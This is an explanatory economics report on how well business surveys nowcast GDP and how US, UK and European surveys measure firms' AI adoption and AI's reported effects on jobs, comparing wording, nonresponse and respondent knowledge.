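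The PMI seems to be better at tracking factories than the whole economy. Schnatz and D'Agostino's *Survey-based nowcasting of US growth* compares the PMI with a survey of professional forecasters over more than 40 years. The forecasters did clearly better on GDP but poorly on industrial production. Tsuchiya's *Is the Purchasing Managers' Index useful for assessing the economy's strength?* (2012) finds the PMI useful for predicting whether industrial production will rise or fall.

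The average record also hides a difference between recessions and expansions. *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (2019) found that most of a nowcasting model's advantage over a simple benchmark came from a few recession quarters, and that the gain in expansions was very modest. The model used many kinds of data, so the result applies to nowcasts in general, but it suggests that surveys, too, help most when the economy turns sharply.

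Surveys don't always give the first signal of a sharp turn, though. Bańbura and colleagues replayed, day by day, the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The largest downward revision to their estimate came in mid-October from hard data, the industrial production figures for September. Later surveys and hard data confirmed it.

### April 2020

In the pandemic, surveys quickly showed how widespread the damage was. On 16 April 2020 the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported that the headline indices of the bank's regional surveys of manufacturers and service firms had fallen to nearly −80. Both were far lower than ever before, even in the Great Recession. Half of the businesses reported lower employment, and more than half had closed at least partly. BLS published the April payroll figures three weeks later. On 30 July, BEA published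 its first estimate of second-quarter GDP, which had fallen at an annual rate of 32.9%.

The surveys were early, but new claims for unemployment insurance, which the government counts every week, gave an earlier sign. Claims had already reached several million a week by the start of April.

*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what the bank's redesigned model would have shown each week. On 3 April 2020, it put second-quarter growth at −2.2%. Two weeks later, the New York and Philadelphia surveys lowered the estimate to −16.4%, about half of the actual fall. In early May, hard data on payrolls lowered it to −143.1%, more than four times the actual fall, before it recovered to about −36% by the end of July. Forecasters in April 2020 did not have this model, which includes a pandemic factor, switched on only from March to September 2020, that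 Almuzara and colleagues could add only with hindsight.

Surveys understated the fall partly because a diffusion index has a floor. If every firm reports a decline, the PMI is zero, whether output fell by 1% or by half. With a PMI of zero, Koenig's equation gives:

0.27 × (0 − 39.58) = −10.7

If the PMI dropped from 50 to zero within a quarter, the equation would give about −14%, including the small term for the change in the PMI. No set of survey answers could have produced an estimated fall of 33%.

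### Gloomy answers and solid growth after 2021

ISM's manufacturing PMI was below 50 for almost all of 2023 and 2024, while GDP grew by close to 3% in each year. The PMI understated growth, but part of the apparent failure comes from misreading a value below 50 as a sign of recession. Koenig's equation translates an average PMI of 47 into GDP growth of 2.0%, so growth of 3% would be a miss of one percentage point, well within the equation's typical error.

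Nowcasts that combine many series also became less accurate. The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021 because of pandemic uncertainty and relaunched it two years later (New York Fed press release, 2023). Almuzara and colleagues tested the new model on past data. The table shows its typical error in percentage points, measured against BEA's first GDP estimate and calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

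| Date of the nowcast | 2006 to 2019 | Late 2020 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before the GDP release | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| One month before | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| One day before | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Before the pandemic, the prediction error shrank as more data came in. Afterwards it was about twice as large, and two extra months of data did not reduce it.

Almuzara and colleagues don't show which series were responsible for the nowcast's misses, so the surveys' contribution is unclear. Surveys accounted for 22.7% of the nowcast's movement in 2021 and 2022, more than any other category of data and slightly more than before the pandemic. In the first quarter of 2022 the final nowcast was 4.1% and BEA's first estimate was −1.4%, a miss that gloomy surveys can't explain. They could help to explain the miss in the third quarter, when the nowcast was 0.5% and the estimate was 2.6%. Over the ten quarters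 from late 2020 the nowcast was too low by only 0.3 points on average, and the miss in early 2022 made up about two-fifths of the total squared error.

Surveys have also been too optimistic. In 2017, ISM's indices and several measures of consumer confidence were high, and many models pointed to annualised growth of 4% or more in the second half of the year. Growth for the full year was 2.3%, according to IHS Markit's *Successful use of ‘soft data’ in nowcast models will depend on choice* (2018). IHS Markit blamed ISM's data, though it had an interest in the comparison because it produced a rival PMI. Still, Koenig's equation supports its point, giving growth of 4.5% if July's PMI of 56.3 is taken as the quarter's average. The New York Fed's nowcast, which used the same PMI along with many hard data series, was 2.0% in mid-August.

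Survey answers and output diverge partly because a diffusion index does not measure the size of changes. Koenig also points out that the PMI does not weight replies by firm size, so it can miss a change that happens in a few large companies. AI may be widening this gap, because a handful of very large companies pay for much of the spending on data centres, which adds to GDP but hardly changes the number of purchasing managers who report a rise.

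Another reason is the mix of industries. The manufacturing PMI gets the most attention, but manufacturing is a small part of the economy. In August 2019 ISM's manufacturing index corresponded to GDP growth of 1.8% and its non-manufacturing index to 2.7%. Weighted by the two sectors' shares of the economy, the combined figure is 2.6%, so the non-manufacturing index almost entirely determines it.

Mood probably matters as well, especially for broad questions. ISM asks about orders, output and staff numbers, which a manager can look up, but the New York Fed's headline question is about general business conditions, so the answer can depend more on what the manager has been reading in the news. Executives' political views could also affect their answers. In US consumer surveys, Democrats and Republicans switch between optimism and pessimism when the presidency changes parties. But none of the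 nowcasting studies above separates political feeling from other sources of error, so any effect on business surveys is still speculative.

### Ten years of the SBU and DMP

The Atlanta Fed's SBU and the Bank of England's DMP avoid some of these problems because they ask executives for numbers, such as how much their firm's sales and employment grew. The combined answers therefore measure how large the changes are as well as how widespread. Yotzov and colleagues compared ten years of these answers with official figures for GDP growth and private employment in the US and UK. They found that the survey measures tracked the official ones in both countries before the pandemic, during the recession and recovery, and afterwards. For the UK, they also matched DMP answers on sales and employment to the same firms' published accounts and found a very strong relationship.

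This is good evidence that the panels represent their economies and that executives report their own figures honestly. It doesn't show that the panels run ahead of official statistics, because Yotzov and colleagues did not test whether the answers improve a nowcast that already includes payrolls and other data. The ten years also include only one recession, a very large one in 2020, when any reasonable measure of business activity would have plunged and soon rebounded. A close match over the whole decade is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The calmer years are a better test, and Yotzov and colleagues report that the panels did about equally well in them.

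The match also concerns figures that a finance chief can look up in the firm's accounts, such as last year's sales. The accounts don't show which sales AI caused. Yotzov and colleagues separately address how well executives predict their firms' ordinary sales and jobs.

### What carries over to AI

The New York Fed asked its regional panels about AI in August 2025, and the Atlanta Fed asked the SBU panel that November. These panels had a good record on other questions, and part of that record carries over because the same people answer and are used to the task. But the PMI earned its standing partly because economists could repeatedly compare its readings with output, through booms and recessions, and learn what they meant.

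Estimating how a survey relates to official statistics takes a long time. ISM has run its survey continuously since the end of the Second World War. Koenig's main equation used 74 quarters of data, and the estimated effect of one PMI point was still imprecise, at 0.27 with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 0.45. BTOS has asked about AI for a little over three years, and in its present wording for only one.

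The change of wording in BTOS disrupts comparisons over time more than changes to the PMI have. In 2002, ISM gave new orders a weight of 30% and inventories 10%, and today it weights all five parts of the index equally. The underlying questions stayed the same, so anyone can recalculate the old index with the new weights. But firms did not see the new BTOS question in 2024, so economists can only estimate the jump that the new wording caused and adjust the older figures by that amount.

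A bigger obstacle is that AI has no equivalent of GDP, an agreed official figure to check survey answers against. PMI users never needed 50 to mean zero growth, because the regression found the right threshold. Economists need a similar official series for AI to work out what one point on the BTOS and SBU scales is worth. With one, they could use both surveys, and the wide gap between the two AI use rates would matter much less. Yotzov and colleagues note that estimates of AI adoption in recent studies differ more than tenfold, though some of this is because the studies cover different years.

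Even with an official series, we could learn little from three years of AI data, because the AI use rate has mostly risen and will correlate with almost anything else that has grown since 2023. If productivity also rises over these years, that will not show that AI caused the rise, or that a higher use rate predicts more of it. The PMI, by contrast, has risen and fallen with GDP through several recessions, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

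Economists can get more observations by comparing industries instead of quarters, as Highfill and Samuels did when they ranked sectors by AI use and compared their TFP growth. This can show whether industries that use AI more grow faster, but not whether the AI use rate gives early warning of a change in the whole economy. Yotzov and colleagues' warning against extending past trends applies here too, because an extra point of AI use may have a quite different effect on productivity in 2027, when the tools are better, than it did in 2024.

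If AI's effects build up slowly, the older surveys probably could not detect them without asking about AI. In Koenig's equation, an extra half a percentage point of annual GDP growth from AI corresponds to less than two points on the PMI, and the equation's typical error is almost four times as large as the effect. A sudden collapse in hiring would be easier to see, and the regional Fed surveys might well show it before the payroll report, as they did in April 2020. Even then, someone would have to ask firms whether AI was the reason.

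In a GDP nowcast, surveys matter early in the quarter and then count for less as payrolls, sales and output figures arrive. Few such figures arrive for AI's effects, so surveys stay useful for much longer, but their errors also go uncorrected for longer. The Census Bureau's planned figures on firms' AI spending would be one of the first official series to check them against. Those figures are annual, so even if the bureau publishes them every year from 2025 onwards, economists will not have ten of them until the mid-2030s.

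## Do firms know whether they use AI?

At the end of 2025, 18% of US firms used AI according to BTOS and 78% did according to the SBU. There is no official series to check either figure against, so economists have to look for the cause of the gap in the surveys themselves. Some of the gap comes from respondents who do not know what their firm uses, but more of it comes from respondents who do know and are answering different questions.

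### From 10% to 78%

Several other measures from the same months fall between the two figures. The table runs from the narrowest definition of use to the broadest.

| Survey and date | What counts as use | Weighted by | AI use rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, September 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services", last two weeks | Firms | 10% |
| BTOS, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions", last two weeks | Firms | 18% |
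| BTOS, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same | Employment | 32% |
| BTOS, November 2025 to January 2026 | Workers use AI in work tasks | Employment | 41% |
| SBU, November 2025 | Large language models | Employment | 54% |
| SBU, November 2025 | Any item on a list of technologies | Employment | 78% |

The original BTOS question covered only AI used to produce what the firm sells. It excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails, as the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains. On 17 November 2025 the bureau started asking about all business functions, and Goldschlag reports that the AI use rate rose from 10% in September to 17.3%. A little of that rise is probably real growth, because the government shutdown suspended the survey for six weeks between the two readings. At the previous year's pace of 3.9 points a year, AI use would have risen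 by a little over half a point in two months, so the new wording accounts for nearly all of the rise.

The effect varied by industry. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services, which include law and consulting. The manufacturing rate more than doubled, probably because a factory can use AI for advertisements and invoices without using it on the production line. A consultancy sells its reports, so a consultant who drafted them with AI could already answer yes to the old question.

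Weighting firms by employment raises the AI use rate from 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Bonney and colleagues found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it.

From November 2025 to February 2026, BTOS also carried a longer set of AI questions, which covered workers' use as well as the firm's. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, which had 41% of employment. Only 18% of firms said that the business used AI, so at least 5% of firms had workers using AI but did not count the business as a user. The respondents at those firms knew about the AI, but presumably didn't think that an employee tidying up a letter with a chatbot makes the business an AI user. The length of time the questions cover may also matter. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier set of extra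 questions that covered six months instead of two weeks, and a longer period catches more occasional use.

Rather than asking a yes-or-no question, the SBU gives executives a list and asks which items their firm currently uses: data processing using machine learning, visual content creation, text generation using large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), image processing using machine learning, robotics, autonomous vehicles, or something else. A firm that ticks at least one item counts as an AI user. In the US, 78% of firms counted as AI users and 54% ticked large language models, so the other 24% ticked only other items.

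Such a list raises the rate in two ways. It reminds people of uses they would not have thought of as AI. The examples printed under the BTOS question in 2025 were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition, and a shopkeeper who made a poster with an image generator might not have thought that any of them applied to her. The list also includes technologies that other surveys might leave out, such as robots, though this matters less. Across the US, UK, Germany and Australia, Yotzov and colleagues found that 41% of firms used language models for text, about 30% used machine learning for data, about 30% used tools for visual content, 9% used robotics and 3% used autonomous vehicles.

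Allen thinks that firm size accounts for a considerable share of the remaining difference, because 27.4% of the firms that answered the SBU's AI questions had 250 or more workers, compared with 2.2% in BTOS. A rough calculation shows the most that size could explain. Suppose that every US firm with 250 or more workers used AI, and that smaller firms used it at the BTOS rates of October 2026, which were higher than those of 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, worked out those rates from the bureau's files, and they come to about 23% for firms with fewer than 50 workers, 28% for those with 50 to 99 and 34% for those with 100 to 249. With each size class's share of US jobs as its weight, the overall rate would be:

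56.2 + 0.266 × 23 + 0.076 × 28 + 0.097 × 34 = 68

That is still ten points below the SBU's 78%, and the BTOS puts AI use among large firms at about 40%, not 100%. Smaller firms must therefore answer the SBU very differently from the BTOS. Allen's breakdown confirms this, since the use of large language models in the SBU was about the same in every size class except the largest. In a firm of ten people, the person who answers the survey probably knows what the other nine are doing. For small firms, the difference has to come mostly from the question or from which firms agree to join the panel, and no published figures separate the two.

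### The trend since 2023

All the surveys show AI use rising, though the BTOS series has two breaks. The table combines the early figures from Bonney and colleagues' 2024 paper and Goldschlag with the fortnightly readings that the consultancy Kent Applied has collected since November 2025 on its page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which is built on Census data. For the second wording, the table gives twelve-week averages, each covering all six of the survey's panels once.

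| BTOS wording | Period | AI use rate, all firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| AI in producing goods or services | February 2024 | 5.4% |
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| *Break: AI in any business function* | 3 November 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 17.9% |
| AI in any business function | 26 January to 19 April 2026 | 18.9% |
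| AI in any business function | 20 April to 12 July 2026 | 20.8% |
| AI in any business function | 13 July to 4 October 2026 | 23.3% |
| *Break: "Super Intelligence"* | 5 to 18 October 2026 | 24.2% |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 19 October to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

The rate rose faster each time under the second wording, by 1.0, 1.9 and then 2.5 points per twelve weeks. The bureau replaces its whole sample every summer, but this contributed little to the last increase, since the final reading from the old sample was 21.5% and the first from the new one was 21.8%.

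The second break followed an executive order in September 2026. Since 19 October, the bureau has asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison points out that a firm answering the new version had last seen the question twelve weeks earlier, with the old name. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of businesses didn't know whether they used AI. That share has since reached 13.9%, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), which adds that nobody has established a link to the new name.

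The AI use rate barely moved after the name changed. The last reading under the old name was 24.6%, and at the pace of the previous twelve weeks the rate would have risen by about 0.4 points a fortnight. The two newest readings are 0.8 and 0.4 points below that path, which is within the usual variation between rounds. However, the bureau changed the examples in the same round, and they now include generative tools for marketing, product design and coding. The better examples could have led some firms to report AI use while the strange name put others off, leaving the published figures much the same.

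Short-term changes among firms of one size can mislead even when the survey wording stays the same. In September 2025, a chart by the investment company Apollo Global Management appeared to show AI use among large firms falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Willison's update of the chart a year later showed the rate for firms with 250 or more workers, under the new wording, rising from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The change in wording makes it impossible to tell whether the dip was real, but no lasting decline followed.

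AI use rose later at small firms. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Census Bureau found a statistically significant rise only at firms with 20 or more workers. By October, 23.3% of firms with one to four workers used AI, a slightly higher share than among firms with five to 19.

The New York Fed has asked its regional panels about AI every August since 2024, and its rates are higher and have risen further. The share of service firms that had used AI in their business processes in the past six months rose from 25% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and 61% in 2026, according to the Liberty Street Economics post *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). Among manufacturers, it rose from 16% to 26% and then 51%. If about 100 manufacturers replied, as in an ordinary month, the 51% could be off by ten points either way, but the rise over 2025 is too large to be chance. The New York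 Fed doesn't count firms that use AI only to search for information, so its high figures don't come from an especially loose definition. The six-month period probably raises them, since a firm that uses AI once a quarter would answer yes here and usually no in BTOS.

In the UK, the share of DMP firms that used at least one technology on the list rose from 61% in February to April 2025 to 71% in the three months from November. This share grew proportionally more slowly than those in the US surveys, partly because a rate that is already high has less room to rise. Once nearly every firm reports using something on the list, the DMP rate will no longer help economists distinguish between firms, though the narrower BTOS question still will for some years.

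European official figures vary as widely as the American ones. The Office for National Statistics found that 9% of British firms used AI in 2023, while about half of the firms Statistics Denmark surveyed in 2024 said they used generative AI. The Bundesbank's panel, which used the same list of technologies as the SBU, put AI use in Germany at 65% in January 2026. The surveys took place in different years and asked different questions, so these figures don't show that German firms are ahead of Danish ones.

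Payment records also show adoption rising. More than half of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying for AI by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

### How much use lies behind a yes

Most firms that say they use AI use it only a little. In the New York Fed's 2026 survey, the median share of workers using AI was 17% at service firms that had adopted it and 7% at manufacturers that had.

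Three-quarters of service firms and more than nine-tenths of manufacturers described their investment in AI as minimal to modest, a category ranging from free tools to a small share of total spending. About 15% of service firms and no manufacturers had committed significant resources, and about 5% of service firms called AI a major strategic investment. Cost doesn't seem to be holding back the firms that use no AI, since it was among the reasons they gave least often. About half said their kind of work doesn't suit AI, more than a third had concerns about data privacy or security, and roughly a quarter thought AI was not good enough yet.

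In BTOS responses from winter 2025–26, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. Sales and marketing was the most common (52% of AI-using firms), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production and distribution were among the least common. Among firms whose workers used AI in their own tasks, 65% reported three tasks or fewer, usually writing, document analysis or searching for information.

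The executives who answered for their firms used AI only lightly themselves. In the SBU, 35% used it for up to an hour a week and 29% for between one and five hours. The average was 1.7 hours a week in the US and 1.5 across the four countries.

Some measures of how intensively AI is used are growing faster than the share of firms using it. In 2025, the DMP's AI use rate rose by about a sixth, from 61% to 71%, while the time UK executives spent using AI rose by about half, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. The share of executives who never used it fell from 45% to 25%. Executives may also report their own hours more accurately than their firm's AI use, since they need to describe only their own week.

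### Who replies to the surveys

BTOS is voluntary and few firms answer it, so its results describe only those that do. About 16% of firms replied in the first months that the survey asked about AI. Bonney and colleagues report that the rate had fallen to around 10% by the winter of 2025–26, or about 117,000 of the 1.2 million firms in the sample.

If 10% of firms reply to a survey and 18% of those use AI, the answers alone are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1.8%, if none of the other firms use it, to 91.8%, if all of them do. The published 18% depends on the assumption that firms that didn't reply resemble those that did, after statisticians adjust for known differences.

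The Census Bureau corrects for nonresponse by giving more weight to replies from the kinds of firm that reply least. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists the categories: state, sector and three size classes (up to four employees, five to 19, and 20 or more). An employer of 25 people falls in the same size class as one with 25,000. If the largest employers reply less often than those with 25 workers, the weights don't correct for it, which would affect the employment-weighted rate more than the share of firms. The weights also can't correct for differences in attitudes to AI between firms of the same size, state and sector.

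The direction of this bias is hard to guess. An emailed invitation to an online form may favour firms that are comfortable with software, but the busiest and fastest-growing firms may ignore it. The fall in the response rate also complicates the trend, because if firms without AI were the most likely to stop replying, some of the measured growth since 2023 is only a change in who answers. The bureau has no direct measure of such errors and warns that its published margins of error do not include them. With 20,000 replies, chance alone should move the national rate by only about half a percentage point either way, so almost all the serious doubt about the figure concerns bias.

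Executive panels have a similar self-selection problem. In the CFO Survey, 602 executives answered the AI questions at the end of 2025, according to the *AI Survey Appendix* to Baslandze and colleagues' study. That is 24% of the full panel of about 2,500, or 45% of the roughly 1,330 who had taken part at least once in 2024 or 2025. Both response rates are well above BTOS's, but everyone on the panel had already agreed to join.

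The SBU and DMP match official sales and employment figures, which shows that the firms in these panels grow at typical rates, but their use of technology may still be unusual. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and better-paying firms use AI more, as do firms with younger directors. If these firms are also more willing to join a central bank's panel, the panel's AI use rate will be too high. Statisticians can correct for a firm's size and industry more easily than for how well it is run.

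### What respondents may not know

In late 2025, between 10% and 11% of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. The Census Bureau keeps them in the total when calculating the AI use rate. In their 2024 paper, Bonney and colleagues defend this because some of these firms expect to use AI within six months and may be unsure whether they have already started. Studies of the older Annual Business Survey leave such firms out, so anyone who compares the two surveys has to adjust one of them.

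Leaving these respondents out raises the BTOS rate from 18% to about 20%. Counting all of them as AI users raises it to about 29%, still below the SBU rate.

People who don't know and answer no are a bigger worry because nothing in the data identifies them. The bureau mostly contacts firms at email addresses they gave for earlier government surveys, so the form often reaches whoever handles official paperwork. When the bureau tested its AI questions in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and were unfamiliar with their firm's technical plans. The tests suggested that these people would correctly choose "do not know", but the later interviews that led the bureau to reword its question showed that some people who answer no are mistaken.

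Respondents in large firms should be the least likely to know whether their firm uses AI. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, and in those the respondent is probably the owner or someone who works beside the owner. Firms with 250 or more workers are only 0.9% of the total, so correcting every wrong "no" among them would raise the 18% share of firms using AI by less than one point. It could raise the employment-weighted rate much more, because those firms have more than half of all jobs. Such errors could explain a good part of why large firms report less AI use in BTOS than in the SBU.

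Even a well-informed respondent may not know that the firm's accounting or payroll software contains AI. Bonney and colleagues accept that BTOS misses such cases, and executives probably miss many of them too. Whether they should count depends on the purpose. A spam filter that learns from examples is irrelevant to whether managers are reorganising work around AI, but it might matter for productivity, because firms can gain from better software without deciding to adopt AI.

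Workers' own use is a more serious omission. In the household survey that Allen cites, 35% of US workers had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week, but in BTOS, firms that used AI at all accounted for only 32% of employment. Those firms could hardly account for all the users even if every one of their workers used AI, and the New York Fed's median for the share who do is only 17%. BTOS leaves out government, but that slight difference in coverage cannot explain so large a mismatch. Millions of people must be using AI for work in firms that did not report it.

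Early surveys found that much workplace AI use happened without managers' knowledge or approval. Allen doubts that hidden use is still a main cause of the differences between surveys, because executives now report so much AI use themselves. The BTOS results partly support him, since firms reported more AI use when the bureau asked specifically about workers' tasks. *Who Adopts AI?*, which draws on the Danish surveys, found that awareness of AI at work is concentrated among managers and highly skilled workers. That fits Yotzov and colleagues' view that executives are the people to ask, though AI may also just be most common in the work that managers and highly skilled workers do.

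### Exaggeration and impostors

Executives may overstate their firms' AI use even when they know the answer. Allen suspects that senior leaders now feel pressure to report AI use, and executives answering a central bank's survey might want to sound up to date. The same panels contain some evidence that this pressure is limited. Across the four countries, 28% of respondents said they personally used no AI in a typical working week, which executives trying to look modern would be reluctant to admit. But it is easier to admit to not using AI oneself than to say the whole company has fallen behind, so the wish to impress could still add a few percentage points to the 78%.

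Surveys that pay their respondents can also attract people who lie about who they are to qualify. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which more than 80% of the people who claimed to belong to a specific group in order to take a paid online survey did not belong to it. They use this to question a paid internet survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that 88% of organisations were using AI in 2025. Someone pretending to be an executive has no firm to describe, and is likely to say yes to a question about AI if that seems to be the way to get paid.

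The SBU and DMP avoid the risk of impostors by recruiting executives by telephone and paying them nothing. Of the four surveys, only the Australian panel faces this risk, and it relies on checks for false answers. Its AI use rate of 59% was the lowest of the four countries, so there is no sign that impostors inflated it, though they could have if Australian firms really use less AI than the others.

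### Executives or a very large sample

Yotzov and colleagues argue that BTOS respondents are typically not executives and so may not know about their firm's AI use. Their own surveys reach fewer firms, but senior managers give most of the answers, about 70% in the SBU and more than 90% in the UK and Germany.

In their 2024 paper, the economists who run BTOS accept that other ways of tracking AI, such as job postings and less representative surveys, have been informative, but they see an advantage in asking a large, nationally representative sample of businesses directly. Firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95% of all US firms and nearly 90% of BTOS replies, but only 38% of SBU replies. The large sample also lets BTOS publish figures by state, sector and firm size, but even so Goldschlag puts the standard error of its sector estimates at one to three percentage points. A thousand SBU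 replies spread over some twenty sectors would leave about fifty in each, and the margin of error on a rate from fifty firms can be as wide as 14 points either way.

Yotzov and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to big companies, where an accounts clerk may not know what the marketing department bought. An executive's answer is probably better for those firms, which have most of the jobs. The criticism has much less force for the millions of small firms, where the bigger danger is a panel that attracts unusual volunteers. A very large sample doesn't remove that danger when nine firms in ten don't reply, but its firms are chosen at random, and the surveyors know something about those that don't reply.

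Allen would match the survey to the question, using BTOS for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the household survey for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the SBU as an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI tools through their employer. This is sensible, although the household figures suggest that BTOS undercounts even the businesses that have adopted AI, unless "adopted" means that the firm itself chose to use it.

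BTOS can track change more closely than the executive surveys, with 26 readings a year to their planned two, but the Census Bureau has reduced this advantage by changing its question twice in a year. The bureau could settle much of the argument about wording by sending the SBU's list of technologies to a random half of one BTOS panel and its own question to the other half. With about 10,000 replies to each version, even a two-point difference would show up clearly, and any remaining gap between the list version and the SBU would have to come from differences in who answers.

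## Can firms say what AI has done to jobs?

About 95% of AI-using firms in BTOS report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. "AI is replacing workers" can describe several different events, so how reassuring this result is depends on which one the Census Bureau asked about.

Take an insurer's claims office with 20 clerks. AI starts to draft the letters that clerks used to write, so a task has moved from people to software, though everyone still has a job. Two clerks then retire, and the manager finds that the office copes without them and leaves the posts empty. Later she dismisses one more. The office now has 17 clerks. But the number of claims has been growing, and without AI the office would have needed 22 clerks by now. The payroll shows a fall of three, one person has been dismissed, and AI has cut headcount by five compared with what it would have been:

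22 − 17 = 5

Economists call all of these events labour substitution, and a survey can ask about any of them. BTOS has asked about tasks and about total employment. The New York Fed asks about layoffs and hiring separately. The SBU, the DMP and the CFO Survey ask how AI has affected the firm's number of employees. The five missing jobs matter most for the economy, but they are also the hardest to report, because nobody at the insurer can observe the 22-clerk office that would have existed without AI.

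### What firms have reported so far

The Census Bureau has twice asked BTOS firms how their use of AI affected total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the two rounds.

| Effect of AI on total employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

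These are shares of the firms that use AI, not of all firms. Bonney and colleagues report the 2% alongside a figure of 66% for firms that use AI to help workers with their tasks. Only 18% of firms used AI at all, so the 66% must be a share of AI users, and the 2% presumably is too.

About 0.36% of all US firms (2% of the 18% that used AI), or one in 280, reported cutting jobs because of AI in the later round. In the earlier round, when about 5% of firms used AI, one in 770 did. The share of AI users reporting cuts fell, but the number of firms reporting them nearly tripled. The bureau's broader question had also brought in more light users by the later round, which probably lowered the share of users reporting any effect on jobs.

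These are shares of firms, so the slightly higher share reporting increases does not mean that AI added jobs overall. Tabarrok finds essentially the same result after weighting firms by employment, but that weighting still ignores how many jobs each firm gained or lost.

Tabarrok reports that AI performed a task that an employee used to do at 10% of AI-using firms, five times the share that reported a fall in employment. At 11%, it performed a task that nobody had been doing. Firms where AI had taken over employees' tasks are only about 2% of all firms. Among them, the share that described the number of tasks as large rose from 2.4% to 7.1% between the two rounds, and the share that called it moderate rose from 13% to 22%.

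Firms that use AI more widely seem to cut more jobs. Bonney and colleagues found that employment declines were associated with using AI in business functions and with investing in AI for operations. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no such association once those two factors were taken into account. This fits the idea that giving a clerk a chatbot rarely eliminates her job, while redesigning a claims department might. But the result is only a correlation, and firms that were already shrinking may have turned to AI to save money. If the link is causal, the low figures so far are a poor guide to what will happen as firms use AI in more business functions, because most firms that use it do so in only a few.

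The UK's official Business Insights and Conditions Survey had similar results. *Generative AI* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, cites the survey's finding that 23% of firms used AI and 4% of those had reduced headcount, which is just under 1% of all firms.

### Hiring less and laying people off

The New York Fed's results look different because it asks about layoffs and hiring separately. In August 2026, 4% of AI-using service firms in its region had laid people off because of AI in the past six months, according to Liberty Street Economics. Another 15% had hired fewer people than they would have without AI, and 13% had hired more. Just over a third had retrained staff. No manufacturer had laid anyone off because of AI, and only a few had hired fewer people.

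A year earlier, *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) reported 1%, 12% and 11% for service firms. The layoff share was 10% in 2024, 1% in 2025 and 4% in 2026, and these swings are probably noise. A share of 1% requires at least 67 AI-using firms, because one firm in a smaller group would round up to 2%. If the survey was near that minimum and got as many replies overall each year, the three layoff figures represent about four firms, one firm and four firms. The hiring figures rest on more firms and barely changed between 2025 and 2026, so they are more reliable.

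BTOS also covers six months, yet only 2% of its AI users reported lower employment because of AI. Some of the difference from the New York Fed's 15% must come from region, industry and date, but the wording probably matters too. If a firm with 50 employees planned to hire two more and hired nobody, its manager could easily answer "no change" to BTOS because the firm still has 50. The New York Fed survey offers an answer that describes exactly what happened. Similarly, 10% of executives in a Dallas Fed survey cited in the 2025 post said that AI had decreased their need for workers, and "need" is a broader word than "employment".

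UK firms that expect AI to reduce their employment expect to do so mainly by hiring fewer people. Yotzov and colleagues report that when the DMP asked some of these firms in January 2026, they expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from lower hiring and the rest from more existing employees leaving. The question went to only a sixth of the UK sample, and only to firms expecting a cut, so the answers probably come from about a hundred firms. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) says that the Bank of England's regional agents, who visit businesses around the country, also report that AI is making firms less likely to hire or to replace leavers, but is not displacing existing staff.

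A hiring cut is much harder to observe than a layoff because it involves no notice, no severance pay and no former employee who can describe what happened. Surveys of employers don't reach the applicants it affects. In the New York Fed's 2025 survey, the hiring cuts were mostly in jobs that require a degree. If firms cut junior hiring while keeping their experienced staff, young workers would be affected first, and some payroll studies suggest they have been.

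Headcount can also stay the same while the jobs change. A firm that replaces five clerks with five data analysts would report no net effect. Executives in the CFO Survey expected routine clerical workers' share of their workforce to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mostly at large firms. They expected growth in skilled technical roles, mostly at small firms, to offset part of that decline. Baslandze and colleagues infer that workers may have to move between firms more than within them, which is a bigger change for a clerk than the small totals suggest.

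### How ticked boxes become a fall of 0.7%

The SBU, the DMP and their German and Australian counterparts asked executives how AI adoption had affected their firm's number of employees over the past three years, and how they expected it to affect that number over the next three. Executives chose from five answers: a rise of more than 5%, a smaller rise, no impact, a fall of less than 5%, or a larger fall. More than 90% chose "no impact" for the past three years. Only 63% chose it for the next three, while 18% expected a fall of less than 5% and 8% expected a larger one.

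To turn these answers into an average, Yotzov and colleagues count a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The remaining 11% of firms expected AI to add jobs, and the published average implies that about 9% expected a small rise and 2% a large one. The calculation is then:

18% × (−2.5) + 8% × (−7.5) + 9% × 2.5 + 2% × 7.5 = −0.7

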